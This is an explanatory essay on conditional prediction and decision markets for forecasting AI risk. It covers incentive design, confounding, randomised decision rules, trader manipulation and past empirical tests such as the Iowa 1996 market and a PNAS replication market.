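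Some conditions do reward dishonest forecasts. Metaculus warns against questions that can only resolve "yes" or not at all, because experienced forecasters will notice and raise their probabilities. An AI example might be "If a developer secretly loses control of a model, will the public find out within a year?" If the public doesn't find out, Metaculus probably won't either, and it will treat the condition as unmet. Forecasts are then scored only if the answer is "yes", so forecasters get the best score by answering 100%.

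Catastrophes create the opposite incentive, to understate the risk. Lehmann gives the example of an employee who forecasts whether her firm will go bankrupt and gets paid only if it survives. Her best answer is 0%, because if the firm fails she won't be paid whatever she forecast. Someone forecasting an AI disaster that would kill her or destroy the forecasting platform has the same incentive.

### Sharing stakes and replacing refunds

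One remedy is to let the same stake support bets in several branches. If a trader makes a called-off bet on each of six possible leaders, at most one of those bets will stand, so $100 can cover a $100 bet in every branch. If she has found the same ten-point error in every branch, she expects to earn $33 whichever of the six leads. A branch with a 3% chance of occurring still adds only $1 to her expected profit, but if she is already betting on the likelier branches, she can add it without tying up more money.

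Polymarket already does something similar for simpler bets. If three companies could win and a trader holds "No" contracts on two of them, at least one of those contracts must pay $1. Polymarket lets her exchange the pair for $1 now and a "Yes" contract on the third company. Gebele and Matthes found that contracts that were almost certain to pay traded closer to $1 in markets with this feature, especially those with many possible winners. This suggests that traders value getting their money back early.

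Bets can share a stake only if their conditions exclude one another. If two developers can tie for first place, both bets could take effect, and the trader could lose $200 with only $100 to cover it. A merger and a warning shot can both happen, so bets conditional on them can't share a stake.

In *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, Bailey (2025) proposes another remedy, which is to replace refunds with joint contracts. Suppose the trader with 100 called-off contracts sees the price rise from 30 to 45 cents and sells them. She keeps the $15 profit only if the developer leads. If it doesn't, the market has to undo both trades, so it can't let her withdraw the profit before the condition is settled.

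She can with the equivalent joint contracts. If the developer's chance of leading is still 40%, her 100 joint contracts are now worth 18 cents each. She sells them for $18 and the 30 contracts against the developer leading for another $18. She paid $30, so she makes a certain profit of $6, which is 40% of $15. Or she can keep the claim to $15 and wait to see who leads. A well-designed refund system could also return her $30 early, but she couldn't sell the claim to the remaining profit.

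Many traders will know less than this example assumes. A trader may be sure only that an accident is more likely if one developer leads than if another does. In the comments on his post, Bailey explains that neither kind of contract lets her profit from this knowledge with certainty. But if the market's estimates of who will lead are correct, she can bet on an accident under the first developer and against one under the second, buying contracts in inverse proportion to each developer's chance of leading. She then makes money on average if the true gap between the two accident risks is larger than the gap in prices. If the chances of leading are 40% and 3%, she needs about 13 called-off contracts on the less likely leader for every one on the favourite.

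Combinatorial markets let people trade any combination of events, so they need someone to offer prices on all of them. Hanson notes that N events have roughly N² possible conditional questions, far too many for ordinary buyers and sellers to find one another. His solution is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and changes it after each trade. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) describes the standard formula, in which a sponsor chooses a number b that determines how much money it takes to move prices. If there are only four combinations and their prices start equal, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 4, which is $1,386 when b is $1,000.

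The formula guarantees a price for every combination, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has researched that price. If b is $1,000 and the other prices are correct, a trader who moves a conditional forecast from 30% to the correct 40% expects to earn about $9 when the condition has a 40% chance, and 68 cents when it has a 3% chance. The sponsor would have to risk much more money to make research on the unlikely branch worthwhile. Each new yes-or-no event can also double the number of combinations the program has to track, so 20 events can produce over a million. Bailey also worries that a visible price on the condition might discourage people from trading in a branch they can see is unlikely.

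Neither remedy requires traders to agree with one another. If most of them share a mistaken belief, the few who see the mistake can still profit, because real events settle the bets. But they can do so only if the condition has a reasonable chance of occurring.

### Paying people before anyone knows the answer

Some designs pay forecasters for agreeing with other forecasters, so they can reward work on a condition with a 3% chance of occurring as well as on one with a 40% chance. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market where people forecast one after another and can see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. When it closes, the final forecast takes the place of the true answer, and the market pays earlier forecasters according to how much closer they brought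 it to that final forecast.

If the previous forecast was p, a forecaster changes it to q, and the final forecast is r, her payment is proportional to

r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Suppose she raises the forecast from 30% to 40%, and her payoff is $1,000 times this formula. She gains about $31 if the final forecast is 42%, but loses about $22 if it is 30%.

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead. Otherwise, someone near the end could profit by misleading the final forecaster. Earlier forecasters have less influence, because the final forecaster has seen several newer pieces of information. Nobody knows when the market will close, so nobody can plan to exploit being last. Under the paper's assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves the forecast and the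 formula pays them nothing.

The assumptions are demanding because everyone has to be rational, care only about the expected payment, and start from the same beliefs before receiving private information. Brown and McCormick argue that the market doesn't generally encourage truthful forecasts when starting beliefs differ. If two groups start from different beliefs, the payments to both depend on which group the final forecaster belongs to. Forecasters of AI risk often disagree in this way, and some also own shares in a developer or work for one, so they may care about more than the payment.

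The design also assumes that people's private information is independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose ten forecasters rely on the same leaked safety report, which should double the odds of an accident. The report should be counted only once, which would raise a 30% forecast to 46%. If each forecaster thinks the others had separate evidence, the market reaches 99.8% after all ten have made their forecasts. The final forecaster believes that figure, and the market rewards the people who pushed the forecast up. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the design on real people.

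Reciprocal scoring is simpler. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other could settle on any of several answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They would win with any of these answers if all three chose it. But if two of them know that the third always does the serious modelling,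 they have to do it too in order to win.

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases and oil prices. One group could win a prize for being close to the truth. A second could win for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. People in the third group knew that their prizes were random. On a standardised scale of error, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. On another measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, scoring against the truth did slightly better than reciprocal scoring.

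Lehmann objects that this didn't test two similar groups predicting each other. Participants may have tried to find the truth because they expected superforecasters to know it. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters did predict each other's estimates of how 13 US policies would affect Covid deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but nobody could observe the true effects, so their agreement doesn't prove they were accurate.

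Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using information that only they have. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But they can't find out by searching what an employee has learned from testing an unreleased AI model. She would score better by ignoring what she knows, even though it may be the most useful evidence anyone has.

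If both teams trust the same misleading safety report, they can agree closely and win their prizes but still be wrong. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked people to predict each other's forecasts of human extinction, shows how hard agreement is to interpret. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the 20% of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts gave a 0.4% chance of extinction by 2100, while the 20% who predicted them worst gave 7%. The first group may have understood the opposing arguments better. But people often assume that others think as they do, so those who already held the majority view would have predicted it well without understanding any other view.

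Lehmann reviewed over 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. In one experiment, players of a simple agreement game soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and were less honest than people who received a flat fee. Coordinating was unusually easy in this game because players had many rounds and could see what each combination of answers would earn. But Lehmann also cites a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues, which found that scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved their accuracy on unlikely events about as much as Brier scoring did.

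A platform could combine the two approaches by scoring the branch that happens against the actual outcome and the others by reciprocal scoring. Forecasters who coordinated on a false number for a developer likely to lead would then run a real risk of a bad score. For a developer with a 3% chance of leading, they would still have a 97% chance of being rewarded for agreeing.

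## Does a conditional price show what a developer's lead would cause?

Suppose a market with many traders prices the chance of a catastrophe exactly right, at 17% if developer A leads in AI at the end of 2027 and 8% if its only rival, developer B, leads. Both prices can be right even if which developer leads has no effect on the risk, so an official who concludes from them that she should stop A from leading to prevent a catastrophe could be mistaken.

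### A leader who makes no difference

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Whoever leads, a catastrophe has a 20% chance if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow. A is better at exploiting rapid progress, so it leads in 80% of fast futures but only 20% of slow ones. Out of 1,000 possible futures, this gives:

| Pace and leader | Futures | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
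| Fast, A leads | 400 | 80 |
| Fast, B leads | 100 | 20 |
| Slow, A leads | 100 | 5 |
| Slow, B leads | 400 | 20 |

A leads in 500 futures, and 85 of them (17%) end in catastrophe. B leads in 500, and 40 of them (8%) end in catastrophe. The whole gap comes from the pace of progress, because progress is fast in most of the futures where A leads and slow in most of those where B leads.

If the official could put A in the lead in every future without changing anything else, 100 of the 500 fast futures and 25 of the 500 slow ones would end in catastrophe, a risk of 12.5%. The risk would be the same if the official put B in the lead. Statisticians write this kind of probability as P(outcome | do(condition)), where "do" means that someone brings the condition about. The 17% and 8% differ from 12.5% because the pace of progress is a confounder, meaning that it affects both who leads and how dangerous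 the future is.

Confounding can even make the safer developer look more dangerous. Suppose A is more careful than B, and its lead cuts the risk by a fifth, to 16% in fast futures and 4% in slow ones. The conditional probability is then 13.6% if A leads, still higher than the 8% if B leads. If the official responded by making sure B always led, she would raise the overall risk from 10.8% to 12.5%.

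### Why honest traders don't price the effect

Anders Huitfeldt's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) made this argument with an imaginary US election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. Voters want to know which winner would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. There are seven equally likely states of the world. In three of them, rebels overthrow Kim Jong-un and there is no attack. Clinton wins one of these and Bush wins two. In the other four, Kim stays in power and each candidate wins two, one of which has an attack. There is therefore an attack in one of Clinton's three states and one of Bush's four, so the conditional price of an attack is 33% if Clinton wins and 25% if Bush wins. Voters who relied on these prices would choose Bush, even though changing the winner wouldn't change whether there is an attack in any of the seven states.

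Everyone in the example knows all of this, so better-informed traders wouldn't move the prices to the causal figure of 2/7, or 29%. The contracts pay according to what happens in the states where each candidate wins. A trader who priced both at that figure would lose money on average to anyone who used 33% and 25%.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight has made the same case several times since 2022. *Prediction market does not imply causation* gives the example of a play-money market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022. Its prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Some of that gap was probably causal, since NATO and Russian planes might have clashed. But a no-fly zone would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to do other dangerous things.

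A price conditional on a pause in AI training could mislead in the same way. If developers tend to pause after seeing something alarming, as OpenAI did in September 2026, an accident may be more likely given a pause than given no pause, even if every pause reduces the risk.

The outcome can also affect the condition. A developer that has a serious accident in 2027 might stop releasing models and lose first place, which would make leading look safer than it is. Dynomight points out that counting only outcomes after the condition's date rules this out, but it doesn't remove common causes. In the example with A and B, every catastrophe could happen after 2027 and the gap would still be nine points.

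### The coin market

In a decision market, someone uses conditional prices to choose among actions. Robin Hanson, who proposed these markets, calls government by decision market "futarchy". Huitfeldt thought that an absolute promise to follow the prices would, in theory, eliminate confounding, because nothing else could then influence both the choice and the outcome.

Dynomight disagreed and described a thought experiment with two coins. In 2025, Bolton Bailey turned it into a real market on Manifold. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B was a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Twenty-four hours before the market closed, traders would learn which way coin B always landed. The organiser would then flip whichever coin had the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it landed heads, and refund all bets on the other coin.

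Coin A is the slightly better coin to flip if nobody learns anything more. But the Manifold newsletter post *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders quickly pushed coin B up to 90%. A trader who buys coin B at 90 cents can hardly lose. If coin B always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and she makes 10 cents. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips coin A and she gets a refund. Another user tried to fix the discrepancy by creating derivative markets, but it remained.

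The 90% figure was a reasonable conditional forecast, since coin B was almost certain to land heads if the organiser flipped it. But it was 31 points too high as an estimate of what would happen if someone flipped the coin straight away.

The final choice in this market would still have been a good one, because traders learned the truth before it closed. Dynomight proposed a harder version in which the market draws a random number from 1 to 30 every day. It closes at once on a 1, reveals the truth about coin B on a 2, and otherwise continues. The market is then as likely to close before the truth comes out as after. Before the reveal, the fair price of coin B is about 74 cents, which is higher than coin A's, so the organiser flips the worse coin if the market closes early. Here the worse coin is only one percentage point less likely to land heads. But coin B would also have the higher price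 if its chance of heads were 45%, which is 15 points below coin A's.

The Manifold newsletter objects that the experiment is artificial. Real decision-makers rarely know the exact odds, don't usually announce that they will reveal the answer just before they choose, and don't have to follow a single price mechanically. The objection is fair for the coin experiment, but AI developers do learn important facts just before big decisions. They test new models and then decide whether to release them, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after such tests. A market on "Will this model cause an accident if its developer releases it?" should have a low price partly because the developer probably won't release a model that fails. The price would be a poor measure of the danger of skipping the tests.

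### When the bias is small

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the prices in both coin markets are badly biased. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set prices but before someone decides. When the decision date is uncertain, he proposes holding a new market just before each possible date, with "wait" as a third option. In Bailey's version, waiting for the reveal gives an 83.6% chance of heads, compared with 60% or 59% for flipping one of the coins now, so the market would favor waiting.

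Hanson calls the general problem "decision selection bias", and his example in *Decision Selection Bias* is a company deciding whether to fire its chief executive. In a simplified version with invented numbers, there is an 80% chance that the shares will be worth $100 if she goes and $90 if she stays, and a 20% chance that they will be worth $110 if she goes and $130 if she stays. The board knows which case it is in, but traders don't. On average, the shares are worth $102 if she goes and $98 if she stays, so traders' own information favours firing her. But they know that the board will fire her only in the first case. They therefore price the shares at $100 if she goes and $130 if she stays, which makes her look very valuable.

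Hanson built his own example to be a worst case, then varied the correlation between the two share values and concluded that the problem is "rare overall". He also argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision-maker uses information that isn't already in the prices. A company can therefore reduce the bias by publishing what its board knows or letting directors trade, and by announcing when it will decide. But *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, an article from January 2026, argues that traders can profit by betting on how well things will go regardless of the policy chosen, while the organisation is harmed by the bad policies that result.

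Hanson's remedies suit a decision made at a board meeting much better than a race between AI developers. Nobody decides on a particular day who will lead at the end of 2027. The result depends on a year of research, hiring and investment that traders cannot observe in December 2026, so new information will arrive between the December price and the outcome.

The bias should shrink as the date approaches. If everyone learns in mid-2027 that progress is fast, the price of a catastrophe goes to 20% whether A or B leads, and the false gap disappears. Prices from the last few weeks of 2027 might therefore be better evidence about effects than today's prices, at least for common causes that have become public. By then, though, it would be too late to do much about who leads.

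### Steering a choice, and how randomness prevents it

Traders in a decision market may also have a reason to lie. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire one of two programmers, here called Ana and Ben. Current prices give Ana a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and Ben 80%. An expert thinks Ben's price is right but that Ana's chance is 70%. If the expert bets honestly, the manager hires Ben and refunds the bets on Ana, so the expert earns nothing for correcting Ana's price. If she instead pushes Ben's price below 70%, the manager hires Ana and the expert profits from her correction. She loses nothing on her false bets about Ben, because he isn't hired and those bets are refunded.

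The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that when the manager always picks the candidate with the best price, no way of scoring the forecasts makes honest forecasting the best strategy for every trader.

Chen and colleagues show that the manager can restore honest incentives by choosing at random, with some chance for every option, and dividing each score by the chance of the option she took. Suppose she hires the candidate with the better price 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. If Ana has the 5% chance and gets the job, scores on her forecast are multiplied by 20. The expert then expects the same reward for correcting Ana's price however likely the manager is to hire her, so the expert gains nothing by steering the choice. Lying about Ben loses the expert money on average, because the manager might hire him and score the lie. Chen and colleagues also prove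 that honest incentives are impossible if any option has no chance of being chosen. Their guarantee covers a trader who thinks only about her current forecast. Someone who trades repeatedly might still mislead others early and profit from their mistakes later.

Maintaining these incentives requires the sponsor to sometimes choose an option that looks worse and to risk larger payouts. If she could lose at most $693 on an ordinary market with a yes-or-no outcome, giving one option a 5% chance of being chosen raises that maximum to about $14,000, and a 0.1% chance raises it to about $693,000.

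Randomness also removes confounding, for the same reason that it does in medical trials. Dynomight suggested in 2022 that a decision-maker roll a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, she refunds all bets and decides however she likes. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and she flips a coin to decide. Traders can make money only by predicting what happens after the coin flip, and the flip doesn't depend on anything else that could affect the outcome.

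*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a reply to Dynomight, relies on a more extreme form of randomisation, in which the decision-maker acts at random 0.1% of the time and refunds all bets otherwise. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for.) The post says that ordinary conditional prices already capture some of an action's effect, because people and institutions sometimes behave erratically. But its full solution requires randomisation, so it doesn't show that ordinary conditional prices measure effects.

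If bets have only a 0.1% chance of standing, the sponsor has to replace a $10,000 subsidy for traders with a $10 million subsidy that it pays one time in a thousand. The post argues that an insurer could cover this for little more than $10,000. Commenters doubt that traders would tie up money for such a remote chance, and one suggests running 1,000 markets on different questions and letting a randomly chosen one count. Another commenter notes that the method works only for people who agree to use it. For example, you can't use it to learn what would happen if Apple sued you, because you can't make Apple decide at random whether to sue.

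Two designs are meant to make the theory more practical. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, replace the scores with ordinary-looking contracts. If Ana has a 5% chance of getting the job, a contract on her finishing on time might cost 60 cents and pay $20 if the manager hires her and she finishes on time. There is no refund if she isn't hired. The expert who gives Ana a 70% chance of finishing on time expects a payout of 5% × 70% × $20, or 70 cents. Her expected profit is therefore 10 cents, the same as in an ordinary market. Traders pay in advance, so they can't lose more than they put in.

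The other design avoids random decisions. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, have traders predict a private piece of evidence that the decision-maker already holds, such as her own test of a product. She can score everyone against the test and still choose the best option every time. In simulations, this did about as well as an ideal reasoner with all the traders' information. But it requires each person's evidence to be independent and equally reliable, and the decision-maker has to report hers honestly. A regulator could try something similar with confidential safety audits of each AI developer, because the audits would exist whoever ended up leading. However, traders would then be predicting audit results, and a good result falls far short of guaranteeing a safe future.

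### What can replace a coin flip

Nobody can randomise which developer leads, so a forecaster who wants causal estimates has to rely on the methods researchers use when they can't run an experiment.

The most direct is to ask about the common causes too. In the example with A and B, a platform could ask for the chance of a catastrophe given each combination of leader and pace. All four answers would be 20% or 5%, depending only on the pace. To estimate the effect of A's lead, the forecaster weights the two answers for A by how likely each pace is overall:

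50% × 20% + 50% × 5% = 12.5%

The ordinary conditional forecast weights the same two answers by how likely each pace is if A leads, which gives 80% × 20% + 20% × 5% = 17%.

Huitfeldt describes this remedy but doubts that it is feasible, partly because each common cause added as a condition multiplies the number of forecasts needed. People may also disagree about which common causes matter, or change their minds while the market is still open. In the comments on his post, a researcher replies that the number of forecasts can stay manageable if each factor directly affects only a few others. AI development may not work that way, since money, talent, regulation and technical progress all seem to affect one another.

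Adjusting for the wrong factor can also hide a real effect. Suppose A's lead would speed up progress because A shares less of its safety research and its rivals panic. A's lead would then cause some of the danger in fast futures, and comparing only futures with the same pace would leave that danger out. Dynomight warns that forecasters should adjust for everything that affects both the condition and the outcome, but nothing that the condition affects, which is often hard and sometimes impossible. A partial solution is to measure the common causes before the race is decided, for example by adjusting for the pace of progress in the first half of 2027.

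Forecasters can also look for events that are almost random. For elections, Hanson has suggested markets that count only if the vote is very close. For AI, forecasters could compare futures in which A narrowly tops a leaderboard with futures in which B does. If the two scores are within the margin of error, luck largely determines who comes first. But this would measure the effect of topping a leaderboard, which is probably small, rather than the effect of a year's head start. A close race might also be unusually dangerous whoever wins.

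Some choices in AI are made by someone who could randomize them. A foundation with 100 good proposals for safety research could choose a few by lottery and let traders bet on the results of all 100. Hanson suggests that a futarchy system randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. A competition regulator would find it much harder to use randomness, because companies whose mergers were blocked at random would presumably sue.

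### A model of the race

A theoretical model provides causal claims differently, by letting its builder change one feature, hold everything else fixed and work out what follows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety reduces the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

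In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. A much simpler model shows why. Suppose each firm's chance of being first equals its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that its AGI is safe equals the share of its budget that it spends on safety. Each firm wants to be first with a safe system. If two equal firms each spent 10% of their budgets on speed, each would have a 45% chance of success. But if one of them raised its share to 20%, its chance would rise to 53%, so neither would stay at 10%. Both end up spending 33% on speed, which is also the risk that the winner's AGI is unsafe. With three firms the risk is 40%, and with five it is 44%.

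Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, and above which they race even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. They find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each improve welfare in some circumstances.

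These results concern how many firms compete and how much they can spend, so they are more useful for questions about mergers than about whether A or B should lead. They also depend on their assumptions. The result about splitting resources assumes that the industry's total resources stay fixed, but a real merger might attract new investors or lead staff to leave and found new companies. And if safety research also made models more capable, firms would have to give up less speed for it.

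The model can still help interpret a conditional price. Suppose traders think a catastrophe is more likely if two developers merge than if they don't. This needn't contradict the claim that mergers reduce risk, because developers may be more likely to merge when AI is advancing so fast that smaller firms can't keep up. Someone who believes that a merger itself is dangerous can also dispute a specific assumption of the model, such as that resources are fixed, which she couldn't do with a price alone.

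### Who needs to know the cause

Anyone trying to change who leads needs a causal estimate, whether they are a government deciding which developer to support, a regulator reviewing a merger, or an engineer choosing between job offers to help the safer company win. In the original example, all of them should use 12.5% for both developers and ignore the gap between 17% and 8%.

People who only have to prepare for what happens should use the conditional probability. If A turns out to be leading, an insurer that will pay $1 million after a catastrophe should charge at least $170,000. If it charged $125,000 because A's lead doesn't cause catastrophes, it would lose money on average. An investor valuing shares should also use the conditional probability, as should a health ministry deciding how many emergency supplies to buy once the leader is known.

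An outsider forecasting whether Anthropic will keep its promise to delay development needs only the conditional probability of a delay given a significant lead. Anthropic, or anyone lobbying it to keep the promise, also needs to know how much a delay would reduce the risk.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

All of this assumes that publishing a forecast has no effect on the future. But officials who read that a catastrophe has a 16% chance if A leads may act to reduce the risk. Suppose strict rules would halve it to 8%, and officials bring them in whenever the published figure is at least 10%. Then no published forecast can be correct, because any figure of 10% or more lowers the true risk to 8%, and any figure below 10% leaves it at 16%.

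A more gradual response does allow a correct forecast. Suppose the risk is 16% if officials don't respond, and each percentage point in the published forecast leads them to reduce it by 0.6 points. The correct forecast f then satisfies f = 16 − 0.6f, which gives 10%. This figure is below 16% only because forecasters expect people to act, though readers might take it to mean that less action is needed. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggests that something like this happened when President Trump announced tariffs. According to the post, markets reacted only about 10% as much as they would have if traders had expected the tariffs to last, because traders thought the government would respond to the fall in prices.

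A question can avoid the circularity by specifying the response, for example "if A leads and Congress passes no new AI law by June 2028". But this adds another branch and brings back confounding, since Congress is more likely to pass a law if AI looks dangerous.

Sometimes the influence is helpful. *Predicting Decisions and Their Effects*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a hypothetical ruler who is leaning towards one decision, sees that a market predicts another, and checks what he might have missed. A trader can make money by betting on a decision and then publishing good arguments for it. If traders could bet on whether Anthropic will delay a model, some would have a reason to look for and publicise safety problems.

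Others would have a reason to mislead. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, study traders who care about the decision itself and might move prices to influence it. A shareholder in A, for instance, could bet heavily that a catastrophe would follow if B led, hoping to turn officials and investors against B. If the plan works and B doesn't lead, the market refunds her bets. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* argues more generally that manipulation costs nothing when the market voids the bets.

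Traders may also be able to change the outcome directly. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) analyses a market with two traders who can both influence the event they are betting on. An employee of an AI developer could be in that position if she had bet that an accident would happen and was responsible for preventing one.

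## How accurate have conditional markets been?

Only a handful of tests of conditional markets exist, most of them small and none about AI. In the best-designed one, traders did well at predicting which scientific findings would hold up. In two more recent trials, traders' estimates were far too high.

### The 1996 Republican nominee

In February 1996, the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange for research and teaching, opened a market on how the US presidential election would go under different Republican nominees. Each possible nominee had a pair of contracts (Berg and Rietz, 2003, *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*). For Bob Dole, one contract paid $1 times his share of the two-party vote, and the other paid $1 times the Democratic nominee's share. Both paid nothing if Dole wasn't nominated, so they were joint contracts with a vote share in place of a yes-or-no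 outcome.

Suppose the two contracts cost 36 and 40 cents. Together they pay $1 if Dole becomes the nominee, so their total price of 76 cents implies a 76% chance that he will. Dividing each price by 76 cents gives the forecast vote shares if he is nominated, 47.4% for Dole and 52.6% for President Clinton.

Between 4 February and 13 March, when Dole had nearly secured the nomination, the market's forecast of Clinton's lead over him averaged 5.2 points. Clinton won by 9.2 points. The traders correctly predicted that Dole would lose, and were off by about two points on his share of the vote.

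Nobody can check the forecasts for Dole's rivals, because none of them won the nomination. On average, traders expected these rivals to beat Clinton by 0.9 points. Berg and Rietz concluded that the Republicans could have used the prices to choose a stronger candidate, and suggested that parties could replace primaries with markets like this one. But the forecasts for the rivals were much more volatile than Dole's, partly because the calculation divides by each rival's small and changing chance of nomination.

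Confounding is another problem. Steve Forbes, a publisher who had never held elected office, would probably have won the Republican presidential nomination only if voters had liked him more than expected. A forecast that assumes he won it therefore overstates how strong a candidate he would have been if party leaders had picked him.

Berg and Rietz also examined how Colin Powell, a popular retired general, would have done. He announced in November 1995, before the conditional market opened, that he wouldn't run, so they instead compared the ordinary market prices for someone formally nominating Powell at the Republican convention and for Clinton winning the election. Over 137 days, Clinton's chance of winning fell by about 0.04 points for each point that Powell's chance of being nominated rose.

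They concluded that Powell would have been a strong candidate. But by the same figures, raising his chance of nomination from 0% to 100% would have cut Clinton's chance only from about 45% to 41%. This probably understates Powell's strength, because a politician can be formally put forward at a convention and still lose the nomination.

### War odds and oil prices

*What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2003) used the same approach before the US invasion to estimate what a war would do to the economy. The paper estimated the chance of war from the price of a contract that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a set date, then looked at how oil and share prices moved when that chance changed.

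If p is the chance of war, the price of an asset should be roughly

p × (value if there is a war) + (1 − p) × (value if there isn't)

When news raises the chance of an event by 10 points but doesn't change an asset's expected value with or without the event, the asset's price moves by a tenth of the gap between those two values. Oil rose by about $1 a barrel for each 10-point rise in the chance of war, so the gap was about $10. At the end of the period studied, oil cost $35 and the chance of war was 75%, which implies a price of $37.50 with a war and $27.50 without one. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1.5% for each 10-point rise, which implies that a war would lower share prices by about 15%.

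An advantage of this method is that only one of the prices has to come from a prediction market. Traders bought and sold about $78,000 worth of the contract on Saddam losing power by June 2003. That is tiny compared with the oil market, but far more than the $3,628 that Leigh and colleagues give for Iowa's whole 1996 vote-share market.

The method also assumes that nothing else moves both prices. Political and labour conflict in Venezuela, another large oil producer, was pushing up the oil price in the same months. Leigh and colleagues adjusted for this using the yield on bonds from Venezuela's state oil company. Even so, their estimates of the effect of war ranged from about $5 to $14 a barrel, depending on the statistical method. They also warned that changes in the Saddam contract didn't cause changes in the oil price, since political news moved both.

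A follow-up, *Using Markets to Inform Policy* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz 2009), found that the relationships continued to hold after the original period. This is good evidence that the original study had measured what traders believed, but weaker evidence that the traders were right, because there was only one war and we can't observe what would have happened without it. The war's immediate consequences were better than traders had expected, and the industries hurt most by news of war recovered. The forecast wasn't necessarily bad, though, because option prices before the war implied a 70% chance that it would lower share prices by 15% or less, and a 10% chance that it would lower them by more than 30%.

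### Could this work for AI leadership?

A researcher could try the same thing with Alphabet's shares and the odds that Google will have the best AI model at the end of the year. If the shares rose 0.2% whenever the odds rose 10 points, leading would seem to be worth about 2% of Alphabet's market value.

The main difficulty is that news that changes the odds also changes the two values in the formula. When Google releases an excellent model, its odds of leading rise, but so do its expected profits if it finishes second. The estimate would then attribute to leadership some of the benefit of having a better model. A war scare could have similar side effects, but a company's leaderboard rank is much harder to separate from the quality of its products.

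The effect may also be too small to detect. Suppose Alphabet's shares move by about 1.5% on a typical day for unrelated reasons. Detecting a 2% effect with reasonable confidence would then require about 225 days on which the odds moved by 10 points. A 15% effect, as in the Iraq study, would require about four such days. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public only this autumn, so it has too little price history to detect an effect of either size.

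Share prices also reflect profits, so they are a poor guide to the chance of an AI accident. The researcher could instead use the price of a contract on an accident, but then both prices would come from small prediction markets, and she would lose the method's main advantage.

### Choosing which experiments to repeat

The best test of a conditional market so far comes from social science. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) asked 162 researchers to bet on whether the findings of 41 online experiments published in the journal *PNAS* would replicate, meaning that they would hold up when someone repeated the experiment. Each researcher received tokens worth $50, and together they made 4,412 trades.

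The team used the prices to choose which experiments to repeat: the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two at random from the 17 in between. As in the hiring example, the random picks and scaled-up payouts left traders with no reason to try to influence the choice. An experiment in the middle group had a 2-in-17 chance of selection, so its payouts had to be multiplied by 8.5.

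A finding counted as replicated if the new experiment showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The new experiments averaged 1,018 participants, compared with 292 in the originals.

| Group | Average forecast | Findings that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highest-priced | 87% | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 2 chosen at random | about 63% | 0 of 2 |
| 12 lowest-priced | 30% | 4 of 12 (33%) |
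| All 26 | 58.5% | 14 of 26 (54%) |

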